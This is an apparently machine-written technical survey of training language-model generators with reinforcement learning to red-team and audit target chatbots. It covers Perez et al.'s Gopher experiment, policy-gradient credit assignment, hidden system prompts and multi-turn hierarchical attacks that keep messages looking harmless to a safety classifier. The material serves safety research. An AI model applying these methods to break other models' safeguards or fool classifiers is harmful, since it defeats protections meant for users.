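# Training language models with reinforcement learning to write test prompts for red-teaming and auditing

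## Language models that write tests for other language models

Red-teaming a language model means searching, as an adversary would, for inputs that make it fail. A failure may be an insult, a leaked phone number, help with a crime or, if the model can use tools, obedience to a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers do this before release so that they can fix the problems they find. They usually recruit people to write the inputs. Since 2022, researchers have also trained a second language model to write them, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

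*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the setup that later systems have kept. A *generator* writes test prompts, the *target model* being tested answers them, and a *judge* scores whether each answer is a failure. Papers also call the generator a red LM, an attacker, an audit LLM or an investigator. Perez and colleagues give the example of a simple judge that is just a short program checking whether the answer contains a social security number. The judge can also be a classifier trained on offensive text, or another language model with a marking scheme.

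### One round of training

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from NVIDIA that illustrates the steps. Each round starts with an instruction to the generator, which the literature writes as z. In this pipeline, z names a kind of failure, gives a specific instance of it and suggests a way to disguise the request. The generator, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, reads z and writes a prompt x. The target sees x but not z, and produces an answer y. The judge compares y with a marking scheme that a larger model wrote in advance for that kind of failure. The reward is 1 for a successful prompt, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for output too garbled to contain a prompt. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights, and the next round begins. In the basic arrangement, the target's weights never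 change.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing the next token is called the *policy*, and the number that training is meant to increase is the *reward*. After each round, the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in prompts that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those in the other prompts.

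Whether a prompt did "better than expected" is often judged against the generator's other attempts. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had the generator write 16 prompts for the same instruction, scored each 1 for success or 0 for failure, then subtracted the group's average and divided by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal. This is common early on, when successes are rare. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups provided any signal at the start, compared with 89% at the end.

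### The basic objective

Reward alone would let the generator drift anywhere that scores well, including strings no person would type. So training also keeps the generator close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from which it started. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big)\right],\quad z\sim\mathcal{D},\ x\sim\pi(\cdot|z),\ y\sim p(\cdot|x).$$

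Here π is the generator's policy, π_ref the reference model, p the target, R(y) the judge's score and D the collection of instructions. (Some judges score the prompt as well as the answer, for instance to require that a harmful answer came from a harmless prompt.) D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(x|z)/π_ref(x|z) over prompts that the generator writes. A prompt that the generator is now 100 times as likely to write as the reference model contributes a value of ln 100, about 4.6, to that average. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence.

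The optimum of this objective has a known form, which makes the role of β easy to see. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it as

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where r(x) is the reward to expect from prompt x and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal generator is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by success. Take one prompt that always works (r = 1) and one that never does (r = 0). With β = 1 the reweighting favours the working prompt by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

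When two prompts work equally well, the exponential is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model was a thousand times likelier to write one of them, the ideal generator is too, and it will almost never write the other. Perez and colleagues added the KL penalty to stop the generator from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. The penalty does discourage this, but nothing in the formula spreads probability over all the prompts that work. Two recent papers on reinforcement learning in general make this point more strongly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it, and they single out weak regularisation and equal rewards as settings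 where this happens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. If these papers are right, better optimisation won't fix a repetitive generator, and the objective has to change.

### Red-teaming and auditing

Some of this work is called auditing. In *CALM*, a system for testing models through their public interface, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish auditing from red-teaming by who does the testing and what the model is tested against. They describe red-teaming as an internal team crafting adversarial prompts to identify risks, and auditing as a systematic evaluation of the model's behaviour against ethical and safety standards set by external auditors or stakeholders.

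In practice, the terms are used more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) lists third-party red-teaming beside the company's own, so red teams need not be internal, and some authors use "auditing" for searches that developers run themselves before deployment. The training method is nearly the same for both. Zheng and colleagues optimise a judge's score with a KL penalty and an exploration bonus, and they compare their method against red-teaming baselines. Access tends to differ more, since a developer can inspect the target's weights, while an outside auditor of a cloud service usually sees only the answers.

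### Why train a generator at all

Training is expensive, and there are other ways to find bad prompts. Access, naturalness and cost separate them.

| Method | Access to the target | Do the prompts read naturally? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | Answers only | Yes | Skilled people's time |
| Sampling from an untrained generator | Answers only | Yes | Many queries per failure when failures are rare |
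| Search over tokens with gradients | The target's weights | Often not | A new search for each failure |
| Trained generator | Answers only | Mostly, with a KL penalty | A training run with many thousands of queries |

Hand-written tests have the advantage of resembling what other people write. But OpenAI says that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and that they can't supply enough examples to train a model to resist attacks. Hand-written tests can also miss failures that nobody would think to look for.

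One can sample thousands of test questions from an ordinary language model without further training, send them to the target and keep those that the judge flags. If the judge flags none, Perez and colleagues point out, that is evidence of low risk on that kind of input. But sampling makes no use of the failures it finds. If one prompt in 100,000 produces a failure, finding the next one takes 100,000 queries on average, however many have already been found. Before turning to reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues tried two intermediate methods on DeepMind's Gopher chatbot. They put earlier successful prompts into the instruction as examples, or fine-tuned the generator to imitate them.

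To measure how much reinforcement learning adds, Padmakumar and colleagues compared their trained generator with the same model without that training, giving both the same detailed instructions. On kinds of failure that the generator had met in training, the share of successful attacks rose from 33.89% to 85%. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the evaluation used the same sort of marking scheme as the reward. On new kinds of failure, judged by fixed detection programs, the share rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, or to 37.8% for a generator trained against a different target, a gain of between 8 and 17 percentage points. That could be an underestimate, because the instructions for some of the new goals no longer matched what the detector tested for, so no attack could count as successful.

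Gradient search can find test prompts without a generator. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) framed auditing as a search for a prompt x and an output o such that the target, always choosing its most likely next token, continues x with o. An auditing objective φ(x, o) scores how well the pair matches the behaviour of interest, for example a harmless prompt in French with a continuation in English. The requirement that x lead exactly to o is all-or-nothing and gives the search no direction, so they replaced it with a smooth term and maximised φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x), where λ sets the weight on the log-probability that the target produces o given x.

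The ARCA algorithm changes one token of the prompt at a time. Trying every token in the vocabulary at each position would require running the target model once per token, so ARCA ranks all the candidates with a quick estimate, computes the true score only for the top few, and keeps the best one. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how the score would change if a token's internal representation shifted slightly, and computing them requires the target's weights. On the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, ARCA found prompts that led to the names of sitting US senators 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier method, AutoPrompt.

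Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are "often unnatural or gibberish". They made them more natural by rewarding text to which the target model assigned high probability and by setting the opening words by hand. Any optimiser can exploit a weak classifier, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. Theirs returned pairs that neural classifiers wrongly scored as toxic, so they scored toxicity word by word instead.

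Jones and colleagues' comparison of their method with that of Perez and colleagues seems fair. They claim that theirs needs much less computation and is more likely to find rare, specific behaviours, and grant that a language model writes more natural prompts. Naturalness matters if the aim is to find what users will run into, and Perez and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid gradient search. Access to the model's internals matters just as much. Jones and colleagues tried to get round the need for it by finding prompts on GPT-2 and sending them to the larger GPT-3. Of 100 prompts that had produced toxic comments from GPT-2, 20% did so again on GPT-3. They left auditing through an interface alone as an open problem.

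Other searches need no gradients. Rainbow Teaming, for example, keeps a varied pool of prompts, mutates them and retains the best. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that such searches often transfer poorly and converge on a few patterns, whereas a trained generator can produce new prompts with little compute after training. They are defending their own trained generators, but they are right that a trained generator can be reused. One can also train a generator without maximising reward. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) takes up a method that trains the generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Two prompts with equal reward should then appear equally often, which the KL-penalised objective does not guarantee.

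The amount of compute used to train a generator varies widely. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training prompts and fit on a single graphics processor. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red at the scale of some of its largest post-training runs.

### Effectiveness and diversity

All of this work aims for a generator that is both *effective* and *diverse*. An effective generator makes the target fail with a large share of its prompts. Diversity matters because a thousand rewordings of one trick reveal only one weakness. The aims conflict because once a few prompts work, the surest way to keep earning reward is to write them again. Raising β pulls the generator back towards the variety of the reference model, but Hong and colleagues found that this made it considerably less effective, since an ordinary language model isn't very good at red-teaming. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverse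 and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods achieved one aim or the other, "but rarely both".

Tava measured the conflict between success and diversity directly by training three generators with a reward for success only. Diversity was the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same harmful request. After 24 updates, the generators kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained model's diversity, while their success rates against a fixed target had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In two runs, diversity rose at first, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, before it fell. The experiment was small, with 26 test requests, and Tava chose the stopping point after seeing interim results, but all three runs ended with nearly the same share of the original diversity.

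Diversity fell less in NVIDIA's experiments, where successful prompts from the trained generators were only slightly less diverse than those from the untrained model. The more successful trained generators were also more diverse. When Padmakumar and colleagues added an explicit reward for diversity, some runs improved in both success and diversity, while others collapsed. Their generator worked from more than 36,000 different instructions, each with its own instance and disguise, and tended to use what they contained. Much of the variety in its prompts therefore probably came from the input z.

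## Prompt writing as a sequence of decisions under partial observability

Reinforcement learning applies to problems in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). For tasks of limited length, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a maximum number of steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing from knowing how it reached that state.

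### Writing one token at a time

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for comparing red-teaming generators, fill in these parts for prompt writing. The state s_t is the instruction z together with the tokens written so far, the action is the next token x_t, and the transition appends it:

$$s_t=(z,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad s_{t+1}=(z,x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Appending a token to the prompt is deterministic, but the generator samples each token at random, and the target samples its answer at random at the end. The episode finishes when the generator writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The target receives the prompt only after that, and the judge then produces a score.

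*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains why the state has to hold the whole text. A language model's next token generally depends on all the earlier ones, so a state that kept only the latest token would not be Markov. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this setup is the default for language models. The full vocabulary is available at every step, and rewards are not discounted, so a reward at the end counts in full for the first token.

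The generator gets very little feedback. In RedRFT, it chooses up to ten tokens and then gets one score for the whole prompt. Even at that length, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts.

### From a final score to a gradient

Let θ stand for the generator's weights and R̄(x) for the average score of prompt x over the answers that the target might give. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training tries to raise

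$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x|z)\,\bar R(x),\qquad \bar R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot|x)}[R(y)].$$

Only π depends on θ. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the sum back into an average over prompts that the generator writes. The probability of a whole prompt is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Putting these together gives the *policy gradient*:

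$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t|s_t)\Big].$$

In practice, the algorithm averages over a batch of prompts and makes each token more likely in proportion to its prompt's score. The formula contains no derivative of the target or the judge, so training the generator requires only the target's answers, while the ARCA search needed the target's weights.

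The formula is correct on average but very noisy. If scores are 0 or 1, a failed prompt contributes nothing, and every token in a successful prompt gets the same weight whether or not it helped. Subtracting a *baseline* b(s_t) from the score reduces the noise. The token probabilities in any state sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(x_t|s_t) over possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is zero. Subtracting a number that depends on the state but not on the chosen token therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If b(s_t) approximates the expected score from s_t, the difference R(y) − b(s_t) estimates the *advantage*, which is how much choosing x_t raises the expected score.

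### Assigning credit to tokens

Perez and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the baseline is a learned *value function* V(s_t), also called a critic. The critic predicts the final reward from the text so far. Theirs was a small network attached to the generator's last layer, and they trained it at every token on the undiscounted final reward.

A value function can divide credit among tokens by tracking how its prediction changes. Take an invented four-token prompt that succeeds:

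| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 1 (actual score) | +0.45 |

The changes add up to 0.80, the gap between the actual score and the first prediction. The second token gets much of the credit, and the third gets a small penalty even though the prompt worked. The fourth token's share is harder to interpret because it also includes any luck in the target's answer.

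The accuracy of this division depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions. One can instead give each token the final score minus the prediction made just before it, here 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.45. That relies less on the critic, but it credits early tokens with everything that happened afterwards. Generalized advantage estimation, which Zheng and colleagues used in CALM, blends the two methods and has a parameter that sets how much to rely on the critic.

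CALM feeds these advantages A_t into proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares the new probability of each token with its probability when the generator wrote the prompt, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t|s_t)}.$$

With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. This limit lets the algorithm make several updates from one batch without moving the policy too far from the one that generated it. Reusing a batch is useful when each new one requires more queries to the target.

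PPO usually applies a KL penalty at each token for diverging from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the standard form, which subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each step. Only the judge's score is therefore delayed until the end.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the generator, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead compares scores within a group, as Tava's experiment does, by subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

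With 2 successes in 8 prompts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in a successful prompt gets the full +1.73.

GRPO can partly distinguish useful tokens from useless ones by comparing prompts. If two of eight prompts succeed, and all eight are equally long and open with the same word, that word gets two advantages of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel. If the word opens both successes but only two of the failures, its advantages add up to a positive number. The comparison works less well further into the prompts, where the texts have diverged and few tokens share a state.

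Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare outcomes more weight, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one prompt in a group of 8 succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven succeed, each has an advantage of +0.38. This is partly useful for red-teaming, since the first prompt to break a resistant target deserves more weight. But if the judge scored that prompt wrongly, training reinforces the error just as strongly.

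*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) argues that training of this kind is barely sequential. If transitions only append tokens, the reward comes at the end, and all tokens share it equally, then the problem is a *contextual bandit*, a single choice among options given some context. In red-teaming, the context would be the instruction and the options would be all possible prompts. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards is close to sampling outputs, sorting them into successes and failures, and fine-tuning towards the successes and away from the failures. On mathematical problems, this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO.

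They also blame equal credit for outputs growing longer during training. GRPO averages over the tokens in each output, so it penalizes each token in a failed 40-token prompt half as much as each token in a failed 20-token prompt. This may also make red-teaming prompts longer, but that is a guess because the experiments were about reasoning.

The main argument seems right for a generator that writes a single prompt. The generator receives no new information between the first token and the last, so choosing tokens one by one amounts to choosing the whole prompt. A critic may help it learn faster, but doesn't change which prompt is best. The equivalence with fine-tuning is looser in red-teaming than in mathematics, because Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty from their derivation on the grounds that it has little effect, whereas Zheng and colleagues found it essential in RedRFT. The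 argument no longer holds once the target can answer between the generator's messages.

### What the generator cannot see

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly. The state still determines the rewards and the probabilities of what comes next, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. The policy therefore has to work from the history of observations and actions. An agent that knew the rules of the process could turn that history into a *belief* b(s), the probability of each possible state s. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

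$$b_{t+1}(s')\ \propto\ Z(o|s',a)\sum_s T(s'|s,a)\,b_t(s).$$

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to s′, and Z is the probability of observing o there.

CALM (Zheng et al.) describes next-token generation as a POMDP in which "the previously generated tokens constitute the observable state". But the process it goes on to use is an ordinary MDP, because the state is fully visible. The generator has access to the instruction and every token it has written, and appending another token depends on nothing else.

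CALM's algorithm doesn't represent a hidden state either. Its policy takes the instruction and the tokens so far as input, while its value function, as written, takes only the tokens. If that notation is literal, the value function must predict an average over all the instructions that could have led to the same text, which would make it a cruder but still valid baseline. The generator already has the missing instruction, so this difference has nothing to do with hidden facts about the target.

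Other papers model much the same process as either a POMDP or an MDP. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) also defines a POMDP for each token, with the token history as the observation. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a red-teaming method, uses an MDP, and so does *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023). RedRFT, which has the same first and last authors as CALM, also treats token generation as an MDP.

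The POMDP label makes more sense for the audit as a whole, because success depends on a target that the auditor can't inspect. But if the target never changes during training, the reward function R̄(x) is fixed, and the generator needs no special method to learn it, since reinforcement learning already learns unknown rewards by trial and error. Hidden information creates a further problem when it varies and the best prompt varies with it.

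| Hidden from the generator | A fixed unknown when | A changing state when |
|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | Training uses one frozen model | The provider updates the model, or training rotates several targets |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | Every test uses the same one | Different deployments use different ones |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The settings stay the same | Settings differ by account or tighten after repeated violations |
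| State of the target's tools | No tools are involved, or nothing they hold affects the outcome | Files, messages or permissions differ between tests or change during one |
| Judge's criterion | One classifier scores everything | Each kind of failure has its own marking scheme |
| Earlier attempts | The reward ignores them | The reward compares each prompt with past ones |

Ordinary training works despite a fixed unknown because the scores reflect its effect. If a filter always blocks a certain phrase, prompts with that phrase get no reward, and the generator stops writing them without needing any other information about the filter. The policy gradient also averages over randomness in the target's answers, since it only requires scores that are right on average.

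A changing state is harder because averaging throws away information that the generator could use. The system prompt might differ between episodes but stay the same within each one. The state of a tool can change partway through an episode, for instance after the target sends an email. In both cases the generator needs a memory of what has happened, or a way of finding out. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) models attacks on automated security systems as a POMDP because an attack takes many steps, and the policy has to stay consistent across them while the state of the environment is hidden.

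NVIDIA's pipeline uses a separate marking scheme for each kind of failure, but the instruction names the kind, so the generator can usually infer the judge's criteria. A novelty reward, by contrast, depends on an archive of past prompts that grows during training and is not part of RedRFT's state. The same prompt can therefore receive a lower reward the second time, even when the state is the same.

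### An example with two hidden system prompts

Suppose a company runs the same model with system prompt A half the time and system prompt B the other half. The generator can't see which one is in use. It knows three test prompts, with these invented success rates:

| | System prompt A | System prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

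With one message and no other information, the best choice is prompt 1, which succeeds 40% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three prompts can't do better, because the success rate would be an average of theirs. So training drives the generator towards prompt 1. An auditor who looked only at the trained generator's output would conclude that deployment B is safe, although prompt 2 succeeds against it 60% of the time.

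If the generator can first ask a harmless question whose answer reveals the system prompt, it can send prompt 1 to A and prompt 2 to B, and it succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of the time. An answer that identifies the right system prompt only 80% of the time is still useful, since following it succeeds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the time. Below about 57% reliability, the generator should ignore the answer and always send prompt 1.

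The comparison between 0.4 and 0.7 overstates the value of the opening question, though, because asking it uses an extra message. A generator that can attack twice, sending prompt 1 and then prompt 2 if the first fails, also succeeds 0.7 of the time. The failed attack raises the probability of B from 1/2 to 5/6. With three messages, asking first works better. One question and two well-chosen attacks succeed 0.90 of the time, while the best plan of three attacks (prompt 1 once, then prompt 2 twice) succeeds 0.82 of the time. These figures assume that repeated attempts are independent and that a failed attack doesn't make the target more resistant to later ones. If it does, a harmless question becomes more attractive.

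Learning to ask the question is also hard. The question earns no score itself, so asking raises the score only if the second message uses the answer. A generator that sends prompt 1 whatever the answer gets 0.4 whether or not it asks, so the policy gradient does not favour asking. Training can reinforce asking or using the answer only after the generator happens to do both in the same conversations.

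### Conditioning on the history

The standard remedy for partial observability is to let the policy read the whole history. The history determines the belief, so a policy that reads all of it can do anything that a policy tracking beliefs could do. It also restores the Markov property. Write c for the hidden system prompt, h for the conversation so far and a for the generator's next message. The probability of a reply v is then

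$$P(v|h,a)=\sum_c b_h(c)\,p_c(v|h,a),$$

where b_h(c) is the probability of system prompt c given the conversation, and p_c is the target's behaviour under it. Everything on the right-hand side depends only on h and a, so one can treat the conversation itself as the state of an MDP.

Using the conversation so far as the state is convenient for language models, which take text as input anyway. Training only has to make the generator respond differently to conversations that call for different messages, without requiring it to calculate any beliefs. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), for example, defines the state as the attacker's goal plus the complete dialogue so far. A paper that defines the state this way can call red-teaming an MDP without assuming that the generator knows everything about the target.

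Shortening the history can undo this gain. Suppose the opening answer reveals whether the system prompt is A or B, some small talk follows, and the generator's context then keeps only the latest exchange. The generator can no longer tell the two cases apart, so it has to treat them alike, and its success rate drops from 0.7 back to 0.4. The critic also has to give the same prediction for both cases, even though their chances of success differ.

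*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists summaries of the state as one way to work around context length limits. In the example, a one-word summary would be enough if it recorded which system prompt was in use, while a long summary of the topics discussed would be useless. If the target gives the same refusal under both system prompts, even a perfect memory doesn't help, because the history contains no evidence of which one is in use.

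### Whole messages as actions

The generator receives new information only between messages, which is a reason to treat each whole message, or *turn*, as a single action. A conversation with five 40-token messages involves 200 token decisions but only five turn decisions, so credit for a late success has to be assigned across fewer steps. However, the set of actions then contains every possible message, and the generator still has to write each one token by token.

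*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses both units. A high-level policy reads the conversation and the harmful request it is meant to elicit, then writes a short guide for the next message. A low-level policy reads the conversation and the guide, but not the original request, and writes the message. The target's reply v_t is added to the conversation, and the cycle repeats.

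The high-level critic estimates the value of a guide g_t as

$$Q_1(s_t,g_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(v_t)-R(a_t)+\gamma V_1(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where a_t is the generator's message and R is the probability that a safety classifier, LlamaGuard, assigns to "unsafe". Subtracting R(a_t) rewards messages that look harmless themselves. The discount γ is 0.99, so harm a few turns later counts almost in full. A clarifying question has an immediate reward of about zero, and its value comes almost entirely from V₁, the prospects of the conversation afterwards. A method that scored only the next reply would have no reason to ask one.

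For the low-level policy, Belaire and colleagues estimate each token's contribution by masking it and measuring how much the score changes. They also mask pairs of tokens, because a sentence with two hostile words can stay hostile when only one is masked. To save computation, they do this only for the five tokens that LlamaGuard attends to most. A further term rewards messages that are close in meaning to the guide. In their comparison, this method gave better results than dividing the reward equally among tokens, as GRPO does with its advantages, or giving more of it to later tokens.

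But masking only measures how a token affects the classifier's score, because the target's reply stays the same while the classifier scores the altered text. A word that made the target comply can still get little credit if the classifier finds the reply just as harmful when that word is masked. Measuring the effect on the target would require sending it every masked version, which would take many times more queries.

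The hierarchy seems to help a lot. Belaire and colleagues trained several versions and tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, against Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a conversation as a success if any of the target's first five replies was harmful. The low-level policy alone succeeded in 31.2% of cases. Adding a high-level policy without training it raised this to 47.0%, and training both levels raised it to 75.2%. Some of the gain comes from having a second model suggest an approach, but more comes from training that model.

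The 75.2% matches their result for a target that saw only the latest message, which is easier to attack than a real chatbot. When the target could read the whole conversation, the same method scored 62.5%, while a competing method, WildTeaming, fell from 65.0% to 10.3%. Belaire and colleagues conclude that tests should give the target the full history, and the size of these drops supports that conclusion. However, the competing methods may have dropped further because of how the researchers adapted them from single-turn attacks to conversations. In a longer test with 30 turns and full history, the full method reached 95% on HarmBench, compared with 35% for the low-level policy alone. Small differences in that test may be unreliable, since the main text and the appendix disagree by ten points on one competing method's score.

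These results don't separate planning from persistence, because counting any success within five or 30 turns also rewards repeated attempts, as in the example with two system prompts. The version without a high-level policy did much worse on the same test, which suggests that persistence alone doesn't explain the results. But a second model could also help by making successive attempts more varied, without using anything it learned from the replies.

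The closest evidence for probing comes from a version in which the high-level policy chooses among ten fixed templates. Belaire and colleagues recorded which template followed which and found that the policy often began by asking the target to clarify earlier parts of the conversation, then moved on to a wider range of personas. They interpret the opening question as a probe, but it could equally be a harmless warm-up, since the order of the templates doesn't show whether the later choice depended on the target's answer. Replacing that answer with one from another conversation would distinguish the two. If the policy were using the answer, its next choice should change and its success rate should fall.

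## The 2022 Gopher experiment and its collapse to one kind of question

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University published the experiment that most later work on trained generators starts from. They made the target chatbot from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, using only a hand-written opening text. The text described a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant and gave a sample conversation. The generator was also Gopher, with a different opening text. Using one model on both sides can help a developer, because the generator may know what to ask about. In one test, it asked for a specific organisation's email address, which the target had memorised.

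The judge was a smaller Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned it on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability r that the latest remark in a conversation was offensive, and the remark counted as a failure if r was at least 0.5. Its accuracy on BAD was 84.5%.

The judge was also biased by its training data. When Perez and colleagues used it to check the generator's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. In BAD the human provocateur always speaks first, so the judge had learned to treat a remark's position in the conversation as evidence of offence. Putting "Hello" in front of each question moved it to second place, and the share of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

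### Four ways to write the questions

All the test prompts were questions that might open a casual conversation. Perez and colleagues first sampled from Gopher without giving it examples, then tried three methods that each built on earlier results.

- **Zero-shot.** Gopher continued a numbered list headed as questions to ask someone. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions.
- **Few-shot.** They put five of those questions into the list as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to exp(r/0.1), so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
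- **Supervised.** They fine-tuned Gopher to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the supervised model further with A2C, the actor-critic method described earlier. To save memory, they froze 64 of its 80 layers.

The reward for a question was

$$R=-\log(1-r),$$

or −3 if the text contained no question mark. This reward grows quickly as the judge approaches certainty. A reply with r = 0.5 earns 0.69, one with r = 0.9 earns 2.30, and one with r = 0.99 earns 4.61. A question that draws a 0.99 reply half the time and a harmless one otherwise therefore earns about as much as a question that draws a 0.9 reply every time, although the second question produces twice as many failures.

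The reference model for the KL penalty was the supervised model. The training loss weighted the penalty by α and the A2C term by 1 − α. The experiment used α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. A lower α lets the generator move further from the supervised model to increase reward.

### More offensive replies, fewer kinds of question

The table gives the results for the 280-billion-parameter generator, and its last row gives those for questions that people wrote for BAD. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher number means less diversity.

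| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

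Even without training, the generator produced 18,444 questions that drew a reply the judge classified as offensive. Some of these are probably false alarms, since the judge's error rate on the BAD dataset was about 15% and it flagged only 3.7% of the replies.

Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty (α = 0.4) raised the success rate from 8.7% to 13.9% with almost no loss of diversity. Lowering the penalty to 0.35 doubled the success rate but cut the share of distinct three-word sequences from 60.5% to 33.3%. At α = 0.3 the generator succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. They exposed a single real weakness, which was the target's tendency to go along with the premise and talk about spying on people or getting away with things.

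At α = 0.4, the generator did slightly better than the people who wrote the BAD questions, with similar diversity and far fewer offensive questions. This comparison favours the generator, because training had adapted it to this target and this judge, while the BAD questions came from conversations with other chatbots. The stronger evidence for automation is that it found different things, since 37 of the 100 phrases most likely to get one of the target's replies flagged did not occur in BAD.

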